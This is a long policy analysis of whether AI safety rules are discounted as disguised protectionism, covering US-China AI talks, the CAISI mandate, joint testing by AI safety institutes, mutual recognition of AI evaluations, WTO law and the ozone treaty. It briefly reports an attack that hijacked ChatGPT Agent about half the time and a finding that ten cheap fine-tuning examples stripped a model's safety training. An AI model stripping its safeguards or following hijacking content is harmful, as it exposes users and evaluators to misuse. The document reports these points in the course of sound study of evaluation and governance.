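Nobody has measured how much foreign buyers or governments discounted these warnings. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but most of that growth came before the first evaluation. The Trump administration has continued to give people reasons to discount the warnings. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks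 "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He may be right about the attacks, but American companies also want the remedy he offered.

### An institute told to oppose foreign rules

When Lutnick changed the US AI Safety Institute's name to CAISI on 3 June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was talking about limits on American innovators, but foreigners make much the same accusation against safety rules.

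The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) keeps much of the safety work in CAISI's mandate. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It must also assess rival countries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them and track the state of international competition. The mandate also requires it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

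Suppose the European Commission drafts a test for whether a model can help hackers, and asks CAISI for comments. CAISI's engineers may know better than anyone which parts of the test work. But if they advise the Commission to drop a part, European officials can't easily tell whether this is an engineering judgement or an attempt to save American companies money. The officials may then show CAISI future drafts later in the process, or not at all.

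The instruction has a more generous reading. An institute that understands testing could spot duplicate or useless tests in foreign rules, and removing those would save money without making anyone less safe. But CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American exports, so foreigners have little reason to trust its opinion of which rules are "unnecessary".

### What happened to the network of institutes

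In 2023 the United Kingdom created the body that became its AI safety institute, with £100 million in funding, and that November the United States launched its own. A year later the American government announced an international network of these institutes. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how their priorities then changed. In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. The American institute dropped "Safety" from its name four months later. The network has since done the same and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

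The testing continued under the new names. NIST lists joint work by the British and American institutes, and a publication by the network on key practices and open questions in measuring AI. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found an attack that could take over its ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and that the company had fixed the problem within one business day. Few people would call that protectionism, since an American institute found the flaw in an American product.

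The United States became less involved in some of the network's work. It had helped to lead the first joint testing exercise but did not take part in the third, which examined AI agents in July 2025. The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States may have lost interest in cooperating, or CAISI may have been busy, as Lutnick had reorganised it only a month earlier.

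China has never belonged to the network, so American and Chinese testers had no shared exercise in which to compare methods before they began publishing findings about each other's models.

### Safety talks inside trade talks

In September 2026 the United States and China negotiated over AI and tariffs at the same meetings. Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, and The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that they discussed both subjects. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

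Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a separate AI dialogue in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also extended their tariff truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods. China agreed to buy American coal, and the Americans pressed it to send more rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

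Linking AI safety to trade makes a safety agreement less likely to succeed. Suppose a safety agreement and a tariff agreement each have an independent 80% chance of success. If negotiators link them so that both fail if either one does, the safety agreement's chance falls to 64%.

But linkage can also save an agreement. If a joint testing programme would cost China $1 billion and bring it only $500 million in benefits, China would refuse. A tariff cut worth another $1 billion to China could persuade it to join. The United States might gladly offer that cut if Chinese testing made Americans much safer.

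The greater danger is to the credibility of safety rules. If a government gives up a rule on AI testing in return for lower tariffs, other governments may conclude that it never really needed the rule. The government that made the trade also learns that strict rules are useful before a negotiation because it can give them up. American officials have encouraged such bargaining by tying the EU's relief from steel tariffs to its technology rules. Kraus adds that in February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan tariffs and other measures against foreign actions that harm American technology companies. Kraus expects the administration to treat even international dialogues about AI rules as a possible constraint on those companies.

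The September agreements show only that officials discussed AI and trade together. Neither government has admitted exchanging a safety measure for a tariff cut. If either had made such an exchange, it would probably have described the two decisions as unrelated.

### Refusing a common body

An international testing body could make warnings about AI more credible, because its staff would not work for either rival government. But a government that thinks its competitors will control the body has a reason not to join.

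At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reports that people from the Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean institutes joined panels that week at an event on global "red lines" for AI. No American official spoke there.

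The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, gives some of the reasons. It says too many international efforts have favoured burdensome regulations, promoted cultural agendas or come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards. The complaint about Chinese companies is close to the charge of capture, but the one about cultural agendas has little to do with trade. Trump took the same position in November 2026, vowing to block "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026).

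Other governments have continued without the United States. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal that leaders or foreign ministers from 18 other countries, and the president of the European Commission, had also signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three requests:

1. Companies should test models before releasing them and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
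2. Governments should coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to each other and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should consider creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. The American absence was unsurprising after what Kratsios had said. China's is more puzzling, because in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. China might object to a body that could verify what its developers do, or prefer one it had helped design. American officials could stay out of a body in Shanghai for the same reasons.

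### Poorer countries and the leaders' advantage

Countries with little AI industry may fear that safety rules will stop them from ever building one. In August 2025 Kraus cited an estimate by Epoch AI that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. If a treaty froze each country's computing power, all other countries together would be permanently limited to the remaining 10%, no matter how safe their models were.

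Whether a safety rule locks in the leading developers' advantage depends on what it limits. Suppose the leaders train models with 10^27 operations, while a Kenyan company uses 10^24. A cap of 10^27 for everyone would hold back the leaders and give the Kenyan company time to catch up. If the rule instead required a very expensive licence for any model above 10^25, the leaders could pay for it and carry on, while the Kenyan company might have to stop at a hundredth of their level. Governments could defend either rule on safety grounds.

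The Finnish and Norwegian appeal addresses this fear. It calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and its second request would help poorer regions with testing. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed it, which suggests some developing countries will support safety rules if the rules come with access to technology and expertise.

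No Latin American or South Asian leader was among the first signatories. Some may have distrusted the appeal, but others may have been uninterested or never invited, so their absence is weak evidence of fear.

China has used this concern in its diplomacy. In 2024 it sponsored a UN resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. This also suits Chinese developers, whose open models are free to download. A government whose universities rely on those models may see an American warning about DeepSeek as an attempt to take away the best AI it can afford. It would then have reason to discount the warning, both because it doubts American motives and because giving up the models would raise its costs.

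### What else could be blocking cooperation

Much of this might have happened even if nobody had suspected disguised protectionism. The United States and China compete for military power as well as sales, and each has reason to fear that the other would secretly break a safety agreement. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which she thinks makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

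American politics provides another explanation. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. That belief would explain Lutnick's complaint about censorship better than trade does. Trump also distrusted international bodies well before AI became important. In his first term he withdrew the United States, or moved to withdraw it, from the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council. He would probably have disliked a UN body for AI even if no American company had stood to lose money.

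Industry lobbying can also weaken safety rules without any foreign accusation. In late 2023, France resisted the AI Act's rules for AI models, though it had proposed the idea itself about 18 months earlier. In between, Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France changed its position a year before Trump won his second term, so American pressure can't explain the change.

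The American rejection of UN governance is the weakest evidence for the charge's influence, since Trump's distrust of international bodies would probably have produced it anyway. CAISI's mandate is the strongest, because rivalry with China doesn't explain an instruction to oppose regulation by foreign governments in general, including allies. Somebody had to think that foreign rules were unfairly burdening American companies. CAISI's name change could easily have come from domestic politics alone.

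The causes also affect each other. A government that already sees another as an enemy will be quicker to suspect its safety rules, and a company that wants weaker rules at home may find it useful to call foreign ones protectionist. Removing the suspicion might therefore achieve little unless the rivalry also eased.

### Cooperation that went ahead

The United States and China reached agreement on AI in autumn 2026 although both had plenty of grounds for suspicion, so the charge of protectionism does not make cooperation impossible. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed on 26 September that they would set up the AI dialogue and the incident channel. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China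 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That same week, AsiaOne reports, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China had called such controls containment for years, but it did not leave the talks.

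The agreements required little of either country's companies. An incident channel doesn't require anyone to accept a rival's test results or delay a product. Keeping humans in command of weapons doesn't make an AI developer lose customers. Presidents Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement on AI in nuclear decisions. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

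So the two governments cooperated where no company stood to lose much. We would expect this if suspicion about trade were blocking the more ambitious measures, but also if both governments simply preferred promises that were easy to keep.

The Paris Call, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, went further in some respects. Ten AI companies signed it along with France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing methods. They also declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. The text also appears on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

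OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call alongside Mistral, their European competitor, so they evidently didn't see this European initiative as a trap for American companies. But they also had little to fear from a declaration without enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed on no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked enforcement. Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

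If suspicion of European motives were the main obstacle to common standards, American companies with European sales at stake should have been the most reluctant to sign. Some signed while their government stayed out, which suggests that something other than their commercial interests kept the government away. However, the examples of Google and Meta are equally consistent with the charge, and neither shows how companies would react to binding rules.

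### How researchers could measure the effect

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the charge. Each event happened once, and rivalry, ideology and lobbying were all present, so we can't tell how it would have turned out without the suspicion of protectionism. An experiment could separate suspicion of commercial motives from general distrust of a rival.

Researchers could recruit officials from countries outside the dispute and show them the same report of a dangerous flaw in an AI model. They would randomly vary whether the testers came from a neutral country or from a rival of the developer's country. They would also vary whether the testers' government restricted imports of the developer's products. Each official would then say whether the finding justified action. The results might look like this invented example:

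| Share of officials who would act | No import restriction | Import restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Testers from a neutral country | 60% | 55% |
| Testers from a rival country | 45% | 25% |

Rivalry alone would reduce the share by 15 points, from 60% to 45%. Adding the import restriction would reduce it by another 20 points for a rival, but only 5 for a neutral country. The researchers could conclude that officials discount a rival's warning much more when the rival also has a trade measure to defend. If both figures in the bottom row were 45%, commercial suspicion would have no effect beyond that of rivalry. With 400 officials in each of the four groups, chance alone would rarely produce a 20-point gap.

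Officials may answer a survey differently from how they would act with a minister or an ambassador in the room, so researchers could also track what the institutes do. If the United States threatened tariffs over one network member's AI rules, researchers could compare that member's joint tests with CAISI over the following year to those of members it had not threatened. The network has only about ten members, though, and Washington is more likely to threaten governments it already gets on badly with, so this comparison would identify the cause less clearly than the survey. It would, however, show whether real cooperation changed.

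## Drafting a safety rule that can withstand the charge

A government can't prove that it doesn't want to protect its own firms, but it can write a safety rule that would be of little use to a protectionist. To do so, it has to give up advantages such as a threshold that happens to spare the domestic industry. Some of these concessions don't reduce safety, but others carry a real risk.

### Two drafts of one rule

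Suppose a country wants independent testers to check powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before anyone sells them there. The United States has a milder policy. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework in August for voluntary tests of whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Foreigners have little reason to object when a government invites its own companies to take a test, but a compulsory test for everyone who sells in the country is more likely to cause a dispute.

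The imagined country has one leading developer, which used 9 × 10^25 operations to train its best model. Foreign competitors have used more than 10^26.

| | Original draft | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^25 operations, or above a set score on a short screening test |
| Requirement | Install a type of filter that the domestic developer already uses | Give a novice no more than a stated amount of help with a serious cyberattack |
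| Who may test | The national laboratory | Any laboratory, at home or abroad, that meets published criteria |
| Test method | The laboratory's own, unpublished | International standards, where suitable ones exist |
| Evidence and comment | No evidence, and the rule applies after 30 days | Evidence, and 60 days for comment |
| Who runs it | The industry ministry, which subsidises the domestic developer and tells public bodies to buy its models | A safety agency with no role in subsidies or purchasing |
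| Decisions | No reasons and no appeal | Written reasons and an independent appeal panel |
| Duration | Indefinite | Three years, unless a review supports renewal |

Sincere officials could have written the original draft. They might have chosen 10^26 because it is a round number, and trusted only the laboratory they knew. But suppose an observer starts with a 30% estimate that the rule is protectionist, and expects a threshold just above the domestic industry's level in 60% of protectionist rules and 15% of sincere ones. The draft's threshold then raises the estimate to 63%. Its refusal to accept foreign tests raises the estimate to 79%, using the likelihoods from the kettle example. The draft also puts the subsidising ministry in charge. If half of protectionist governments and a quarter of sincere ones would do that, the estimate reaches 89%.

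The original draft would also do badly before a WTO panel, assuming the TBT Agreement applies to AI models. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one trained with 9 × 10^25, so risk doesn't explain why only the foreign model needs a test. Under the necessity test, an exporter could also propose the obvious alternative of letting a competent foreign laboratory run the same checks.

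### A trigger that catches home firms

Anyone can see that lowering the threshold to 10^25 brings the domestic developer's best model under the rule. This ends the developer's exemption without making the public less safe. It takes more of testers' time, because the lower threshold also covers weaker models that are probably harmless.

That drawback limits how far a government should lower the line. If the domestic developer's best model had used only 10^23 operations, a line low enough to cover it might also cover hundreds of weak models and leave testers less time for the dangerous ones. It would be better to set the line by risk, even if that leaves the domestic model below it, and publish a commitment to apply the same test to any domestic model that crosses it.

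A compute trigger is easy to verify but misses some dangerous models. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people can download a model and retrain it to ignore its safeguards with almost no extra compute. In one experiment Gomes cites, ten training examples costing less than $0.20 compromised a model's safety training. The redraft's screening test would catch a small but capable model that someone modified and sold, but neither trigger would catch a criminal who modified a downloaded model for private use.

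A screening test gives the regulator more discretion than a compute threshold does, and a protectionist could use that discretion to single out foreign models. The regulator can limit it by publishing the passing score and letting developers run the test themselves.

### Requirements on results

The original draft requires a particular type of filter that the domestic developer already uses, so only its competitors have to redesign their products. The redraft limits how much help the model may give and lets each developer decide how to stay within the limit. The TBT Agreement, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires governments to write technical regulations in terms of performance instead of design "wherever appropriate". The United States saved its shrimp ban partly by making a similar change.

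Hadfield and Clark (2026) take the idea further in *Regulatory Markets*, proposing that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. A licensed regulator could work in several countries, and a government could recognise tests run by another country's regulator. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. Companies might prefer the most lenient regulator, so the plan depends on governments auditing the regulators closely.

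Requirements on results are only as good as the measurements. Suppose 100 volunteers with no hacking experience attempt a simulated attack with the AI model's help, and another 100 attempt it with only the internet. If 15 succeed with the model and 10 without it, the model seems to raise the success rate by 5 percentage points. But the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 1,400 volunteers in each group.

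A regulator that decides case by case how to treat such uncertain results could give the benefit of the doubt to domestic firms but not foreign ones. The redraft should therefore specify the number of volunteers and how the agency will treat an unclear result. A large trial would also be a heavy fixed cost for a small developer, domestic or foreign, so the agency might require one only after a warning sign had appeared in cheaper tests.

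A limit on results also has a safety drawback, because a model can pass the test and still be dangerous. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which says that current tests often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. A required filter would at least be present in every product. A cautious government might combine a limit on results with a few basic precautions that any developer could take, such as keeping records of serious misuse.

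### Whether different laboratories get the same result

Accepting foreign tests makes sense only if competent laboratories would reach similar conclusions about the same model. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two public tests:

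| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores at first differed by more than 5 points. The three teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After they fixed this, the scores were within 2 points of each other.

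The gap in reading comprehension arose because the teams had deliberately written different prompts to see how much prompting mattered. The Americans gave detailed instructions, let the model reason step by step, and spent extra time improving the prompts, while the other two teams gave only basic instructions. If this had been a test of a dangerous skill with a legal limit of 80, the American laboratory would have banned the model and the other two would have cleared it.

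Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance, and a protectionist could exploit it in ways outsiders would rarely notice. A national laboratory could spend three weeks looking for dangerous abilities in a foreign model and three days on a domestic one, then truthfully report that only the foreign model had failed. The redraft should set a minimum effort that applies to every model and require laboratories to record what they tried.

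The network's test of AI agents in July 2025 was larger but says less about agreement between laboratories. According to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, each trying different settings. The exercise did find several ways for a result to be wrong:

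- AI systems that graded the agents on fraud and leaks disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They were usually more lenient.
- Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% to 40% of failed hacking attempts, so a model could look less capable than it was.
- In Farsi, agents often left harmful tasks unfinished because they couldn't operate the tools. The Canadian team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

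*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models in it. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and analysed results in Kiswahili, but the public records show no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any exercise. Either institute may be able to run a test, but a foreign regulator has no published results to judge whether it can.

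There is evidence that three well-equipped teams could align their scores on simple public tests after sharing their code, but no comparable evidence for tests of dangerous abilities, where the questions may be secret and the right amount of elicitation is harder to define.

### Mutual recognition in practice

OECD work on mutual recognition distinguishes between accepting another country's rules and accepting its conformity assessment. If France accepted Japan's rules, a model that was legal in Japan could be sold in France without meeting French requirements. If France accepted only Japan's conformity assessment, it would keep its own requirements but let a Japanese laboratory check whether the model met them. The redraft accepts only the foreign assessment, so it doesn't lower the importing country's level of protection if the foreign laboratory is competent.

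Governments have done this for decades with ordinary products. NIST's *Mutual Recognition Agreements for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment* describes agreements between governments that set up the procedures. They typically work as follows:

1. The exporting country names laboratories that it considers competent to test against the importing country's rules, usually after an accreditation body has inspected them.
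2. The importing country reviews the list and can object to a laboratory.
3. A manufacturer has its product tested at home, and the importing country accepts the report.
4. The importing country can still check products on sale, and can suspend a laboratory that makes serious mistakes.

Some agreements recognise only test reports at first and add final certificates later. Progress can be slow even between friendly governments. The United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six sectors in 1998. It worked for telecommunications equipment but not for electrical safety, and the two sides didn't fully recognise each other's inspections of factories making human medicines until 2019.

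ECIPE (2022), a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, argues that trade policy can remove unnecessary certification costs without stopping regulators from doing their jobs. Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, found that agreements on standards increased trade between the countries that joined, but not necessarily with others. When a region adopted a common standard, rich countries outside the region sold more to it and developing countries outside it sold less. Chen and Mattoo suggest that firms in poorer countries suffer more from stricter standards and gain less from a larger market. Mutual recognition raised trade more consistently, unless the agreement contained restrictive rules of origin, which limit its benefits to products made in the member countries. A later version of *Regionalism in Standards* found that members of agreements with such rules traded more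 with each other at the expense of imports from elsewhere.

An AI agreement could contain the same restriction. Suppose the country accepts a British laboratory's report on a British model but not its report on a Brazilian one. The laboratory's competence can't explain the difference. The redraft avoids this by accepting reports from any approved laboratory, whatever the developer's nationality.

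Recognition also removes only the cost of duplicate testing. These trade figures come from manufactured goods, and nobody has measured how much AI developers would save or whether recognition makes foreign governments less suspicious. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, notes that companies are often unsure whom to hire to check their compliance. With a public list of approved laboratories, companies would know whom to hire for this rule.

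The main danger is that developers will choose the weakest laboratory. Suppose a country recognises five laboratories. Four miss 10% of dangerous models and one misses 40%. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous will pick the bad laboratory, giving the model a 40% chance of being passed. If the regulator assigns models to laboratories at random, the chance falls to 16%. If the regulator also finds and removes the bad laboratory, it falls to 10%. The regulator could find it by sending all five the same model, with known dangers, and comparing their reports.

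A drawback of random assignment is that a developer might have to give model access to a laboratory in a country it distrusts. Testers can learn a lot by sending questions to a model on the developer's servers, but they learn more if they can examine its internal workings.

Governments are still some way from recognising each other's AI tests. In November 2026 the United Kingdom and Norway agreed to share good practice on testing, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and doesn't commit either country to accept the other's test results.

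### What international AI standards measure

Following an international standard would take some discretion away from domestic officials, and it can create a legal presumption that a rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. But it is difficult to find a standard that covers the danger.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known international AI standard that companies can be certified against. Its requirements concern management procedure: a company has to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to deal with them, and keep reviewing the process. The standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give a hacker. A company could follow it carefully, discover that its model was good at breaking into banks' computer systems, judge the risk acceptable, and keep its certificate.

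Good management still matters, since a company that never looks for dangers is unlikely to find them. But a government that accepted the certificate instead of a test would know how the company made its decisions but little about the model. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Position*. ISO 27001, an information security standard, governs how a company manages security, whereas AI standards also need to cover how a model behaves. The paper proposes machine-readable labels reporting a system's bias, energy use and data sources. These labels would make systems easier to compare across borders, but they wouldn't show whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

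The agency could also base its laboratory criteria on ISO/IEC 17025 now. That standard sets out what makes a testing laboratory competent, from staff training to record-keeping, and regulators already use it for many products. ISO and IEC have been working on standards for testing AI itself, and the agency could adopt one once a good one exists.

The institutes' own network, NAAIMES, has produced something closer to a test method. *Best Practice* (2026) explains how outside evaluators should choose, run and debug automated tests. But it doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results, which are the parts the redraft needs most. It may not help in a WTO dispute either, because the Appellate Body in the tuna case rejected a standard from an organisation that not every WTO member could join, and this network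 has only ten members.

Consensus is also slow. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years to develop. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it falls 216-fold over three years. If experts considered a threshold of 10^26 operations sensible when they began drafting, the same capability would need only about 5 × 10^23 by the time they published the standard. Standards are therefore better suited to things that change slowly, such as how to qualify a laboratory or report uncertainty. The agency should set the threshold itself and revise it more often.

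### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Publishing the evidence for a safety rule shows when the rule has no safety justification, and a comment period lets exporters suggest cheaper alternatives before officials have committed themselves. But publishing some evidence may be dangerous, because the best evidence that a model can help hackers might be a set of instructions that hackers could use.

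The institutes haven't resolved this conflict. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but what to share is still an open question because disclosing methods can help others reproduce dangerous capabilities.

The redraft could separate the evidence by how dangerous it would be to publish. The agency would publish the type of attack it fears, the test design, the scores with their margins of error, and the passing mark. It would keep successful prompts and working attack code secret, but show them to approved foreign testers, including some from the complaining countries. Those testers could tell their governments whether the danger was real without revealing the details.

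Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that used cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models. Such systems aim to let a tester evaluate a model without the developer revealing the model or the tester revealing the questions. These systems can't show that the questions were fair, so someone acceptable to both sides would still have to examine them.

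Lam's study of draft measures suggests that more documentation doesn't make up for a lack of evidence that others can check. A five-page summary with one test that any foreign institute can rerun might make the rule more credible than 500 pages that nobody can verify.

The WTO recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments, but the TBT Agreement lets governments act first and hear comments afterwards when urgent safety problems arise. A protectionist government could declare an emergency whenever a foreign competitor was about to release a product. The redraft should therefore make emergency rules lapse after six months and apply to domestic and foreign models from the same day. Six months is still a long time if a model earns most of its money in its first year, so the emergency power would remain the easiest part of the redraft to abuse.

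### Subsidies, appeals and expiry dates

A government may subsidise AI and test it for safety, but different officials should do each job. Under the original draft, the industry ministry would embarrass itself by failing a model it had paid for. A separate safety agency has less reason to be lenient. The agency may, however, have less expertise and computing power than the ministry, so it needs its own budget. Public bodies can reasonably insist on buying safe AI, but a preference for domestic AI belongs in a different law, so that nobody mistakes it for a safety measure.

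The American testing institute, CAISI, shows how hard it is to separate testing fully from advocacy for national interests. In February 2026, NIST promised support for rigorous measurement and said, in the same sentence, that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. An institute can do both honestly, but after that statement a foreign official has reason to ask for the institute's test logs.

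Independent appeals make it harder to favour domestic firms in individual decisions, but they create a risk if a developer can sell a model while its appeal is pending. The redraft should keep the model off the market until the panel rules, but give the panel a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, so that a weak decision can't shut out a competitor for long. Foreign specialists on the panel would make its rulings more credible abroad. The panel would need clearance to see secret evidence in some cases.

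An expiry date helps remove rules that are no longer needed. If models become much better at refusing dangerous requests, a once-useful test may only add costs. But a fixed expiry date can also end a rule that is working, especially if the companies that dislike it lobby hard in the final months. It would be safer to set different expiry terms for different parts of the rule. The restrictions that hurt trade most, such as any requirement to retest a model in the country, could lapse automatically after three years. The basic duty to test dangerous models could continue for one more year if the review was late, but the agency would have to explain the delay publicly.

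### Convincing a tribunal and convincing a rival

A panel judges the rule itself, but a rival government also wants to know who will run it and whether they will treat its companies fairly next year. The features therefore differ in value to each of them:

| Feature | Value before a tribunal | Value with a rival government | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that catches home firms | High | Moderate | The clove cigarette ruling; inference for rivals |
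| Results instead of methods | High | Moderate | The shrimp rulings; inference for rivals |
| Foreign test results | Moderate | High once the rival's own laboratories qualify | Measured trade effects for goods; inference for trust |
| International standards | High if a suitable one exists | Low if the rival thinks competitors wrote it | The sardines ruling; inference for rivals |
| Evidence and comment | Moderate | Low if the rival can't repeat the tests | Treaty duties; Lam's mixed results |
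| Separation from subsidies | Low | High | Inference |
| Independent review | Moderate | Moderate, more with foreign members | The revised shrimp guidelines; inference for rivals |
| Expiry dates | Low, though regular review matters | Low until something actually expires | The palm oil rulings on review; otherwise inference |

The redraft would have a good chance before a panel. Its trigger covers the domestic developer, its limit applies to every model, and an exporter would struggle to find a milder rule that caught as many dangerous models. It could still lose if the agency approved only laboratories in allied countries without a good reason, or kept the same threshold after the evidence had changed.

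The observer who began at 30% would also be reassured, though not all at once. With the likelihoods used for the original draft, a trigger that covers the domestic developer lowers the estimate to 17%. With the likelihoods from the kettle example, the promise to accept foreign tests barely changes the estimate. Putting a separate agency in charge lowers it to 11%. If all the sincere governments that made the promise would approve a foreign laboratory, but only 10% of the protectionist ones would, the first approval lowers the estimate to about 2%.

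That figure is probably too low because these features aren't independent evidence. Skilled trade lawyers could advise a protectionist to adopt several of them together. An observer who started at 90% and accepted every likelihood would still be at 72% when the redraft appeared, and at 32% after the first approval.

For a rival like China, the most valuable concession would be approval of a Chinese laboratory. This is also among the hardest concessions to make, because even a capable laboratory might have to follow its government's orders about what to report. The country writing the rule could ask for complete logs and repeat a random sample of the tests. If it still refused every Chinese laboratory, it should say openly that it distrusts the Chinese government, because calling the laboratories incompetent would invite the charge of protectionism again.

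An easier first step would be to repeat the 2024 exercise with a Chinese laboratory. The teams could use an open model and public questions, as the three institutes did, so nobody would have to reveal secrets. If their scores still differed after they had compared code, both governments would know it was too early to rely on each other's tests.

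## Trade restrictions agreed by treaty and those imposed alone

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, bans trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, yet no government appears ever to have challenged that ban at the WTO. The European Union's charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods is milder, but Russia, China, India and the United States have all objected to it. This is partly because exporting countries helped write the ozone rules and poorer ones received money to follow them, while the EU designed its charge alone. Some researchers want to enforce AI safety through trade restrictions agreed by treaty, but AI lacks many of the conditions that made the ozone treaty work.

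### How the ozone treaty restricts trade

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. They also destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. If only some countries gave them up, factories could move to the others, and the ozone layer would be little better protected.

The treaty's members therefore agreed to restrict trade with outsiders. Under the amended text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, they had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-members. But members may exempt a non-member if they find that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has submitted data to show it, so a government that didn't want to join could still keep trading.

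The ban put more pressure on outsiders as more countries joined. Suppose complying would cost a country $100 million, and losing all its trade in CFCs and refrigerators would cost it $400 million. If members account for 10% of that trade, staying out costs $40 million, so the country stays out. If they account for half, staying out costs $200 million, so it joins, which adds to the pressure on the next country. The treaty now has 198 parties, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

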